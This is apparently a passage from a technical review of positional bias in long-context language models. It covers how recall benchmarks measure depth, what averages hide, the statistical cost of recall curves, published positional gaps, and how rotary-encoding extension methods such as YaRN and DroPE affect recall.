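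On LongBench v2, those selected chunks came to about 9,000 tokens, and the model did as well reading them as it did in its best result with windows of 32,000 to 1 million tokens. So the answers often seem to depend on a few passages, and a high score need not mean that a model can combine evidence from an entire long input. A tester could also add position to such suites by using Khan's scores, which estimate where the evidence for each question lies, to group the questions and compare results. The estimates would have to be right, and questions with early evidence might be easier for reasons unrelated to position.

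| Test | Depth | Length | Facts needed | Distractors | Results by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Tester sets it | Tester sets it | One | Unrelated text | Often, as a grid |
| RULER | Varies within tasks | Tester sets it | One to many | Filler, decoys or similar passages | Not in the usual score |
| NoLiMa | Tester sets it | Tester sets it | One, plus an inference | Text with little word overlap | In a separate analysis, not in the main score |
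| MRCR v2 | Varies with the conversation | Grouped, up to 1 million tokens | One of several near-identical items | The other copies and the rest of the conversation | Not in the usual score |
| HELM Long Context | Depends on the task | Capped at 128,000 words | One to many, or a whole plot | Similar passages, repeated requests or the rest of a novel | One score per task |
| LongBench v2 | Not controlled | Length of the real material | Varies | The rest of the material | Not in the usual score |

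### What an average can hide

Suppose one model recalls 95% of facts at the start of the input, 50% in the middle and 95% at the end, and another recalls 80% at all three depths. Both average 80%, so the average doesn't show the first model's 45-point drop in the middle.

Averaging over more depths makes a narrow weakness even harder to see. If a model scores 95% at ten depths and 50% at an eleventh, its average is 90.9%, about four points lower than it would be without the weak spot. A test with 100 items has a margin of error of about six points at that score, so it could easily miss the difference.

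An average does put a limit on how bad the worst depth can be. If k depths count equally, then

worst depth ≥ 100 − k × (100 − average)

in percent, because the worst case puts every error at one depth. An average of 80% over three depths allows a worst depth as low as 40%. An average of 98% over eleven depths still allows 78%. Only a score very close to 100% rules out a sizable gap by itself, and only for that task at that length.

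The same limit applies to averages over tasks. With 13 equally weighted tasks, a model could average 92.6% on RULER by scoring about 93% on every task, or by scoring 100% on twelve and 4% on the last. The second case is unlikely, but a model could plausibly handle all the retrieval tasks, fail at multi-hop tracing, and still have a respectable average.

### From one fact to several

A model that almost always finds a single needle can still do poorly on tasks that need several. If it finds any one fact 98% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all of eight facts 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. At 95% per fact, it finds all eight 66% of the time. If the misses cluster, for example because the model often misses facts in one region of the input, the share of eight-fact questions it gets fully correct would be higher than these figures, because many of the misses would fall on the same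 inputs.

Near-identical items cause a different difficulty, which a single needle in unrelated filler does not. The model may find all the items and choose the wrong one. The bound from Bansal and colleagues in the previous section implies that if one token from each of seven lookalikes scores within one point of the right token in an attention head, the right token receives at most 28% of that head's weight, even with no other text in the input.

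In a multi-step task, the question doesn't name everything the model has to find. To learn what X5 holds, the model finds "X5 = X4", then looks for X4, and so on until it reaches a number. If each of five steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed 77% of the time. The model with scaled attention scores in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* would have looked perfect on a needle chart at 64,000 tokens, but it failed most of the variable-tracing questions at that length.

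A developer who reports only the needle score may therefore be measuring the ability that fails last. Harder tasks, however, make the effect of position more difficult to measure, because when a question depends on five facts at five depths, a wrong answer doesn't show which fact the model missed. One remedy is to hold four of the facts in place and move the fifth, which again multiplies the number of trials.

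### The cost of a recall curve

Suppose a tester wants to know recall at each depth to within five percentage points. For n independent trials and a true recall of p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The required number of trials is largest at p = 0.5, where a margin of 0.05 requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.2, or 385 trials. Testing eleven depths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, takes 4,235 trials. At one million tokens per trial, the model reads about 4.2 billion tokens for one task at one length.

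Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the test would cost about $34,000. The real figure is probably higher, because TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists a double rate for requests above 272,000 tokens. It also lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. At these rates, the same test would cost about $61,000 with 900,000-token inputs and about $4,300 with 128,000-token inputs. This difference may help explain why recall curves are easier to find at shorter lengths.

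Fewer trials are enough when recall is high. At 95%, the formula gives 73 per depth. But the tester doesn't know the recall in advance, and an accurate figure matters most at the depth with the lowest recall. The formula is also unreliable near 100%, and it gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* instead uses Wilson intervals, which still work near 0% and 100%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so a chart cell based on 20 trials can show a perfect score even if the model misses one fact in ten.

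Even with 385 trials per depth, the difference between two independently measured depths has a margin of error of about seven points, and reducing it to five takes 769 trials at each. Picking out the best and worst of eleven depths also biases the gap upward. If true recall were 50% everywhere, chance alone would produce an average gap of about eight points between the best and worst measured depths. At a true recall of 95%, it would be about three and a half. Running fresh trials at only those two depths, and reporting the gap from the fresh trials, corrects this bias with relatively few extra trials.

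Testers could save most of the cost by putting eleven unrelated facts into each document, one per depth, and asking about them one at a time, instead of building a separate input for every depth. Because the document comes before the question, the model's KV cache for it can be reused for each question. Willison lists cached input at $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the full price. If only the first of the eleven questions is charged at full price, the input bill falls by about 86%, before any charge for storing the cache. The comparison between depths is also fairer because every depth is tested on the same filler. The drawback is that the model could confuse the fact it is asked about with the ten others, so the facts should be of different kinds, such as a door code, a birthplace and the color of a boat.

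### What developers report for current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives MRCR v2 scores for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) covers a model released on December 2 with a 4-million-token window. The company's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) covers an earlier model from June.

| Model | Test | Input length (tokens) | Score (%) |
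|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 near-identical items | 256,000–512,000 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 near-identical items | 512,000–1 million | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 near-identical items | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 near-identical items | 512,000–1 million | 73.8 |
| SubQ Savant | RULER, 13 tasks | 4 million | 92.6 |
| SubQ Savant | LongBench v2 | 8,000–2 million | 68 |
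| SubQ 1.1 Small | Single needle | 1 million and 2 million | 100 |
| SubQ 1.1 Small | Single needle | 6 million and 12 million | 98 |
| SubQ 1.1 Small | RULER, 13 tasks | 128,000 | 99.12 |

GPT-6 Astra averaged 100.0% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, which leaves no room for a positional gap on this task. Its average of 96.3% in the longest group does leave some room. If each of the eight items is the target equally often, the model could have scored about 70% on one of them and 100% on the other seven. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell by almost 18 points between the two groups, and OpenAI's table doesn't show whether the losses were concentrated at particular depths. The scores are each model's best at any reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a lower setting may get worse results.

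Subquadratic tested SubQ 1.1 Small on the easy needle test at up to 12 million tokens, but reports the hard test at 128,000. The needle result is still informative, because the company trained the model mostly at 1 million tokens and retrieval held up at twelve times that length. But the announcement gives one score per length, although the test places its fact at controlled depths, so a 98% score could mean misses spread across depths or concentrated at one. Savant's 92.6% at 4 million tokens is a more demanding result, but it also combines 13 tasks and all depths in one figure.

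Savant's 68% on LongBench v2 includes lucky guesses. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it did not know the answer, it knew about 57% of the answers. Subquadratic gives no other company's scores alongside this result or its RULER result. It does compare models on AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions that require reasoning across several documents, with inputs of about 100,000 tokens. Savant scored 84.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 84.2%, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 82.2% and Haiku 5.5 81.8%, and Google's Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is around seven points, so the top four are too close to rank. None of these scores shows how accuracy varies with the position of the relevant information in the input.

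Comparisons between the leading models are harder still. OpenAI's table leaves the MRCR cells empty for Anthropic's and Google's models, and neither OpenAI's nor Subquadratic's table covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The earlier Kimi K3 has a million-token window. Its technical report gives benchmark scores at that length but no recall by depth, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

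Fern 0.1, which the startup Mirendil announced in October, has the largest window of these new models, at 10 million tokens. According to 杨 (2026, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*), Mirendil has used RULER to check that the long window basically works and will publish its full long-context results later. At that length, a recall curve with eleven depths and 385 separate trials at each would take 42 billion tokens.

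## How large is the positional gap, and when does it appear?

Published positional gaps range from zero to 94 points, and a single model can show almost the whole range. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, MiMo-v2-Flash solved mathematics problems placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of news and encyclopedia text as reliably as problems placed at the end. When the surrounding text consisted of unanswered mathematics problems, its accuracy was 98% at the end and 4% in the middle. Both inputs were the same length, so length can't explain why the gap appeared only in the second.

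### The share of the window in use

Veseli and colleagues measured input length as a share of each model's context window. They tested six open models, with windows of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, on four sets of 100 short puzzles. Each puzzle went at the start, middle or end of padding text, and the whole input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They then asked two true-or-false questions. One was answered directly in the text (such as "Is Julie younger than Julian?"), and the other required combining several statements.

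When the input filled no more than half the window, the models generally did worst with the puzzle in the middle. When it filled more of the window, accuracy on puzzles at the start fell to the level of those in the middle or below, while accuracy on puzzles at the end held steady. With its window full, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about puzzles at the end and worst about those at the start. Trends were similar for questions about real Wikipedia pages.

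The U shape therefore disappears in a full window, but the positional gap does not. Veseli and colleagues measured the depth of the U as

(first − middle) + (last − middle)

and set it to zero unless both ends beat the middle. A model that scores 60% at the start, 60% in the middle and 90% at the end gets a zero on this measure, despite a positional gap of 30 points.

These results make it hard to compare models using tests at a fixed length. An input of 8,000 tokens fills the window of Llama-3-70B but only 6% of the window of Llama-3.1-70B. If both follow the general pattern, the test will show a preference for late text in Llama-3-70B and a U-shaped curve in Llama-3.1-70B, even though they would behave alike at equal shares of their windows. A test at 128,000 tokens doesn't show how a model with a million-token window behaves once that window is more than half full.

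The share of the window that is filled can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues, 20 passages filled about 70% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window and 18% of the 16,000-token version's, yet the two U-shaped curves were almost identical. An advertised window may be only a rough guide to the lengths a model handled often in training.

The size of the gap also depends on the material. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions about computer code in inputs of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the relevant code at the start, middle or end. Most models did better when the relevant code came late, particularly in COBOL, an old business language. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-405B scored about 60% in Java, but only 40% in COBOL when the relevant code was at the start. The inputs were equally long, so the difference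 probably comes from how familiar the model is with each language.

Position seems to affect whether a model finds the relevant text more than how well it reasons from that text. In the study by Veseli and colleagues, when models correctly answered a question whose answer was stated in the text, they also got 72% to 82% of the matching reasoning questions right, and position hardly mattered for some models. When they missed the stated answer, they got only 35% to 52% of the reasoning questions right, and accuracy was clearly lower when the relevant text was in the middle of the input.

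### When a question needs several facts

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongPiBench, a recall benchmark in which each question requires about ten pieces of information. The benchmark includes inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, but the published experiments used inputs of about 32,000 tokens.

To test the effect of position, the researchers kept all ten pieces within one sixteenth of the input and moved that section from the start to the end. The main task was to find all the rows of a table that matched a description. GPT-4o-mini found between 96% and 100% of them at every position. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the positional gap fell from 54.5 points with 7 billion parameters to 18 with 14 billion.

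Separating the rows did more damage to the stronger models. A Claude Haiku model found all ten rows when they were adjacent, 74% when they were about 240 tokens apart, and 64% when they were spread across the whole input, about 3,600 tokens apart. Most of the loss had already occurred at 240 tokens, so distance itself may not be the main problem. A model can copy an unbroken block once it has found the beginning, but it has to find scattered rows one by one.

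The other tasks provide weaker support for the claim about distance. When the models had to pick out relevant Wikipedia passages, spreading the passages across the input lowered the Claude model's score by less than four points. Scores on a programming task varied by 20 points or more, but they did not decline steadily as the distance grew. Each task was built from only 15 to 20 original examples, so noise could account for much of that variation.

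The flat position curves also depended on a favorable prompt that stated the question both before and after the table. When the question came only after the table, as it does in many tests, GPT-4o-mini's positional gap grew from 4 points to 64. It still found every row at the start of the input, but only 36% of the rows in section 3 of 16. This fits the effect of the causal mask.

### Competing passages

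Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, by Hutter, Rau and colleagues, tested this setup by giving four models 5 or 10 passages of 100 words each and moving the passage with the answer to every position in the list. The other passages were random passages, passages that were related to the question but lacked the answer, or ordinary search results, which might also contain the answer.

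When the answer was placed among random passages, the three larger models showed no significant positional bias. Among related passages that did not contain the answer, moving the answer from the first of five places to the last lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 12.45%, compared with 1.16% among random passages. The same move among related passages raised Mixtral-8x7B's score by 6.81%. On a second set of questions, Llama-2-7B did best with the answer in the middle. Five passages total only about 500 words, so a positional gap can appear in very short inputs if other passages compete with the right one.

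Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, argue that the bias is marginal in practice. When they moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy varied by less than four points, from 79.0% to 82.7%. They then replaced one weak distractor with a hard one, a passage that lacks the answer but leads the model to attempt one more than 80% of the time. With the relevant passage first and the hard distractor last, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.9%, about twice the change from moving the relevant passage.

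The researchers next used the five top results from real search systems and tried several orders. These were the accuracies, in percent, with their strongest search system:

| Model | Best result first | Best result last | Random order | Best results in the model's preferred places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.53 | 71.33 | 71.00 | 71.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.13 | 69.60 | 69.87 | 69.60 |
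| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.33 | 74.40 | 74.60 | 74.33 |

No order of the retrieved passages was significantly better than a random one. Cuconasu and colleagues say this is because search systems also rank hard distractors highly. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from systems that search by meaning included at least one hard distractor. Putting the highest-ranked passages where the model attends most therefore draws its attention to distractors as well as to the answer.

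This explanation is convincing for short lists of search results, but the conclusion doesn't extend to long documents. The controlled gap was under four points, so a better order could not have raised accuracy much. The accuracies are also averages over many questions, so a new order can correct some answers and spoil others without changing the average. The order can therefore still matter to someone who depends on one particular fact.

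### Formats and attempted repairs

Gupte, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?*, tested models on GM-Extract, a benchmark made from 92 control variables used at General Motors. Each input described 22 or 25 variables in about 4,000 tokens, either as structured lists or as prose. The model had to name the variable that matched a description and give the number of the document that contained it.

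The shape of the curve depended on the format. With lists, Vicuna-7B named the right variable 63% of the time when it was in the first document and 36% when it was in the fourth. With prose, it scored 64% at the first document and 77% at the tenth. The model was much worse at identifying which document contained the information, giving the correct document number only 2% of the time for the fourth document in a list.

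The researchers tried three repairs. One rescales position numbers by different amounts in different attention heads, another changes a single component of the model's internal vectors that tracks position, and the third fine-tunes the model on examples with the answer at many positions. The table gives the percentage of variables named correctly, averaged over positions:

| Model and format | No repair | Rescaled positions | Changed component | Fine-tuning |
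|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, lists | 53 | 60 | 65 | 59 |
| Vicuna-7B, prose | 72 | 77 | 71 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B, lists | 64 | 55 | 54 | 47 |
| Llama-2-7B, prose | 79 | 74 | 71 | 54 |

Most of the repairs helped Vicuna, a version of Llama-2-7B trained on conversations, but all of them harmed the original Llama-2-7B. Small differences in the table are weak evidence because the benchmark used only ten questions. Running each question 50 times reduces the effect of random variation in the model's replies but doesn't show how the model would handle other questions.

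Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model with a 128,000-token window, did much better without any repair, naming 98% of the variables in the lists. When the researchers increased the input to 12,000 tokens, it still named 97%, but its accuracy in giving the document number fell from 96% to 84%. Gupte and colleagues attribute the decline to a fuller window, but that seems doubtful because 12,000 tokens is less than a tenth of the window.

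### Evidence from newer models

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) reports tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These models have since been replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In their needle test, the researchers, all at Chroma, placed a fact at 11 positions in inputs of eight lengths. Position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as inputs grew. It fell faster when the question and the fact were less similar in meaning, and distractors lowered it further. Chroma sells retrieval tools, which let customers send a model less text, so it benefits from evidence that long inputs harm performance, but it doesn't obviously benefit from the finding about position.

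Results by depth for models released in 2026 are scarce. The most detailed are in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, which compares the middle of the input with the end for four models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on grade-school mathematics changed when the problem moved from the end to the middle:

| Model | Surrounding text | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
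|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Solved problems | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Unanswered problems | −32 | −16 | −18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Solved problems | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Unanswered problems | −36 | −40 | −50 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Solved problems | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Unanswered problems | −20 | −38 | −34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Solved problems | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Unanswered problems | −56 | −44 | −54 |

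Each condition used only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. The large drops are too big to be noise, but they may not be failures of recall. In tests of five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to middle problems matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end, so the models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. A problem at the end has the advantage of being the last thing the model reads before replying, where people usually put a request.

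Newer releases don't always have smaller gaps. At 64,000 tokens with solved problems, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points in the middle, while the earlier MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88. But on science questions at 8,000 tokens, the newer model lost 22 points and the older one lost 6.

In recent models, position can also affect tasks other than recall. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put the same piece of evidence at four places among ten short items and asked the model for a probability. Claude Opus 5 changed its estimate less when the evidence came first, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect of position. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose promising materials from a long list and picked almost nothing from beyond the first 100 entries, while Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list.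 Both models chose more evenly when shown the candidates in small batches.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) extends multi-document tests to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Developers' published results do little to make up for the missing data. In May 2026, *Positional Failures* checked the main results tables for its four newer models and found no scores from any of seven well-known families of long-context tests.

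### When to trust a flat curve

A test that is too easy can hide a positional weakness. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends on a margin m, which measures how clearly the right answer stands out from the alternatives:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose also that moving a fact from the end to the middle always lowers m by 1. The same disadvantage then produces very different gaps:

| Task | m at the end | Accuracy at the end (%) | Accuracy in the middle (%) | Gap (points) |
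|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 6 | 99.75 | 99.33 | 0.42 |
| Hard | 1 | 73.11 | 50.00 | 23.11 |
| Nearly impossible | −4 | 1.80 | 0.67 | 1.13 |

A flat curve is good evidence that the gap is gone only if the model makes a fair number of mistakes at every depth while scoring well above chance. If it scores nearly 100% everywhere, the result shows that position doesn't matter for that task, but a harder task could still reveal a gap. For example, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately at every position, even with its window almost full. This is an improvement over the 2023 models, but only on an easy task.

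Surrounding text that competes with the target can make the test harder. When solved problems surrounded the target, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an accuracy of at least 94% throughout, with no drop in the middle at any length. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, its accuracy at the longest length was 98% with the target at the end and 76% with it in the middle. A convincing test should also cover the lengths people will use and, if they will put the question only after the text, do the same.

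Even then, a flat average can combine tasks with opposite curves. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models did worst in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but most did best there when choosing a missing sentence. The researchers attribute that peak to superficial clues such as repeated words rather than to good comprehension.

Finally, the test needs enough questions to detect a gap that would matter. *Mixing Matters* (2026) recommends keeping the distractors fixed and comparing the same questions across positions, which removes much of the noise. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested rules for a coding agent at five positions in a file and found no sign of a U-shaped pattern (p = 0.94), but notes that the data are equally compatible with a U too small for the study to detect.

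## Does extending the context window remove the gap?

Context extension lets a model accept longer inputs, and further training on long documents can keep its average recall high, but neither guarantees equal recall at every position. Most extended models still show a gap when researchers test recall at different depths, and the clearest exception comes from a very easy needle-in-a-haystack test. Nearly all extension methods alter rotary position encoding, so what they can fix depends on how that encoding works.

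### How rotary encoding represents position

Rotary encoding splits the d entries of each query and key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. At position m, it turns the arrow for pair i through an angle of

m × b^(−2i/d)

where i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1 and b, the base, is usually 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. With 128 entries per key, the fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The values do not rotate, so position affects how strongly one token attends to another but not what it receives.

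The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Moving both tokens 100 places along turns both arrows equally and leaves that angle unchanged, so only the distance between the tokens matters. If r is that distance and θᵢ = b^(−2i/d), the score before the usual division by √d is

A₀ cos(rθ₀ − φ₀) + A₁ cos(rθ₁ − φ₁) + …

where each A and φ depends on what the query and key contain. The score is therefore a sum of waves, some of which repeat every few tokens and others only over tens of thousands.

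### Does attention fall with distance?

Suppose the query and key point the same way in every pair, so that every φ is zero. All the waves then peak at distance zero and drift out of step as the distance grows, so the score tends to fall. Su and colleagues, who introduced rotary encoding, presented this decay as an advantage and proved an upper limit on the score that generally shrinks with distance. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) mistakenly treats the limit as proof that attention must decay, but the limit can fall without lowering scores that are already well below it.

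Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, tested whether attention scores decay with distance. Scores decayed when every query and key was the same vector of ones, but not when the vectors were random, where the expected score is zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any distance, some key receives the most attention at exactly that distance. In Gemma 7B, a few heads use the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions in this way to attend to the previous token, whatever it contains. The model as a whole relies mainly on the slowest pairs, which barely change from one token to the next and so are better suited to matching content.

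Recall depends more on how far a key that resembles the query outscores a random one. According to *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), this advantage depends on the sum of cos(rθᵢ) over all dimension pairs, which tends to fall as the distance r grows. If the base is very small, the sum becomes negative at some distances, where random tokens outscore similar ones.

*Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) reports that attention weights in trained models fall exponentially or faster with distance, while *HoPE* (2024) found a U-shaped pattern with extra weight on the first tokens. These results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the first measurement leaves out attention sinks. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that the rotary formula can favor some positions without favoring either end in particular. Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et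 al. found that the causal mask and residual connections also create positional bias, so a better encoding might remove only part of the gap.

### Stretching 8,192 tokens to 131,072

In a model trained on inputs of 8,192 tokens, with a rotary base of 10,000 and 128 entries per key, 14 of the 64 pairs of entries never complete a turn within the training length, and the slowest rotates only 54 degrees. At 131,072 tokens, the slowest pair would make 2.4 turns, mostly through angles that never occurred in training.

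*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) offers an explanation of why this breaks attention. In a trained head, queries and keys tend to point in opposite directions, so most scores are negative. The first token's key is close to zero, so its score is too, and attention goes to this sink unless another key matches the query unusually well. In an overlong input, the extra rotation mixes the directions of queries and keys, so many irrelevant keys get positive scores and the sink loses its attention weight.

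Position interpolation avoids the unfamiliar angles by dividing every position number by 16, so that position 131,072 gets the angles that position 8,192 had before. This makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. In the fastest pair, their angles now differ by 3.6 degrees instead of 57. If the query and key are aligned at distance zero, moving the key one token away now reduces this pair's contribution by 0.2% (cos(1/16) ≈ 0.998) instead of 46% (cos(1) ≈ 0.54). So small a difference would probably make it hard for a head to pick out the previous token, which may be one reason why interpolation needs fine-tuning. According to Tang and colleagues, a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to extend LLaMA models to 32,000 tokens.

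Raising the base leaves the fast pairs nearly unchanged. A method called NTK-aware scaling, which first appeared in a Reddit post, multiplies each θᵢ by 16^(−2i/(d−2)), which in this example is the same as raising the base from 10,000 to about 167,000. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found that across four models, a higher base, and so slower rotation, came with more retrieval heads, the attention heads that find a needed fact and copy it.

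*YaRN* (2023) treats each pair according to c, the number of turns it completes over the training length. Pairs with more than 32 turns keep their speed, because the model has seen all their angles many times. Pairs with less than one turn slow down by the full factor of 16. For those in between, YaRN multiplies the angle by

(1 − γ)/16 + γ, where γ = (c − 1)/31

Here, 26 pairs keep their speed, 14 slow down fully and 24 fall in between. The table shows how many times slower three of the pairs turn under each method:

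| Pair | Tokens per turn before extension | Interpolation | Raised base | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (i = 0) | 6.3 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle (i = 32) | 628 | 16 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Slowest (i = 63) | 54,000 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 ln 16 + 1)² ≈ 1.63. This sharpens the softmax, which counters some of the dilution in longer inputs. The multiplier depends on the extension factor and not on the input length, so a short input gets the same sharpening as a long one.

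LongRoPE replaces the formula with a search for the best factor for each pair, and extends the window in stages to as many as 2 million tokens. Its successor, LongRoPE2, builds on the observation that slow pairs get little useful training even within the original window, because few training texts contain long-range connections. According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), LongRoPE2 guides the search by how well the model predicts needles in long text. It then trains the model on short inputs with the original angles and long inputs with the rescaled ones, to preserve performance on short inputs.

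### Removing the encoding and training on long documents

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that rescaling can't work well without training on long inputs. To keep the slowest-rotating pairs within the angles seen in training, any method must slow them by at least the extension factor. Heads that match content rely mainly on those pairs, so slowing them shifts how these heads attend to distant text.

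Their alternative, DroPE, removes the position encoding after pretraining, then briefly trains the model without it at the original input length. The causal mask still gives the model some information about order. In one experiment, the researchers trained a half-billion-parameter model on 14 billion tokens with rotary encoding, then on 2 billion more without it. It predicted text as well as a model that kept the encoding throughout. A model trained without the encoding from the start did worse, apparently because its attention was slower to learn to distinguish positions.

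A milder option is to remove rotation only from the slowest pairs. Barbero and colleagues found that this improved models with 2 billion parameters. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slow components gradually and reports gains at up to 256,000 tokens. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found that retrieval depends on the slow pairs. This is compatible with the other results because disabling a pair also removes the content it carries, whereas stopping its rotation removes only the position signal.

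In practice, developers usually combine a rescaled encoding with further training on long documents. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a raised base and YaRN for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen-3, and puts Qwen-3's share of long data at 75%. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) found that including extra long texts was critical for precise retrieval. Such training takes a lot of compute. Extending Llama-2-70B to 32,000 tokens took 57,740 GPU hours, a figure cited in *MrRoPE* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

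### Accepting an input and recalling from it

A developer who announces a 128,000-token window may mean that the model accepts an input of that length and still writes fluently, that its average recall remains good at that length, or that it recalls information equally well from every position in the input. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The usual evidence for fluency is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Gelberg and colleagues used YaRN to extend a small model to twice its training length, without further training, and compared it with the unextended model, given only the most recent text that fit in its window. Perplexity stayed steady in both cases, but neither model could retrieve facts far from the question. Predicting the next word mostly requires nearby text, so a model can have low perplexity while making almost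 no use of the first half of its input.

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) view perplexity more favorably in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*. They extended one model, Llama-2-7B, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens by several methods, using the same billion tokens of training data. Among the fine-tuned methods that kept full attention, those with lower perplexity also performed better on long tasks. Perplexity therefore seems more informative after a model has trained at the new length. The fine-tuned full-attention methods generally worked well up to 32,000 tokens, but performance beyond that length remained a problem.

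Reported average recall varies with the method and the amount of training. Gelberg and colleagues tested models at twice the training length on three tasks that required retrieving one or more needles from among several. Interpolation without further training scored zero on all three tasks, YaRN scored between 0.5% and 17.8%, a raised base between 16.5% and 21.1%, and DroPE between 23.3% and 41.6%. Even DroPE missed most of the needles, and these scores average over depth. LongRoPE2's reported "effective context" of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B is likewise evidence of average performance, not of how even it is across positions.

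Tian, Zhu and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B, whose base is 500,000, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, as in the worked example. With YaRN and no further training, the model's RULER score fell from 95.5% at 8,000 tokens to 89.5% at 64,000 and 79.9% at 128,000. Their variant, MrRoPE-Pro, changes how much the in-between pairs slow down and scored 86.6% at 128,000. YaRN and MrRoPE-Pro had almost the same perplexity at that length (2.38 and 2.34), but on a harder key-value retrieval task YaRN scored 9% and MrRoPE-Pro 27%.

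A larger extension factor can also reduce accuracy on short inputs, as the loss of fine position information would suggest. *Beyond Needle(s) in the Embodied Haystack* (2025) tested YaRN on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and found that a factor of about 4 worked best. A factor of 16 helped slightly on inputs of 256,000 to 384,000 tokens but lowered accuracy on inputs shorter than 64,000.

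### Recall by depth after extension

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. Before extension, Lucie-7B found a needle at every depth in inputs of up to about 4,300 tokens and failed on longer ones. After a training phase aimed at 32,000 tokens, it succeeded at almost every depth in inputs of up to nearly 34,000 tokens. The two exceptions were in inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, with the needle 10% to 30% of the way through. Both disappeared after a final phase of training.

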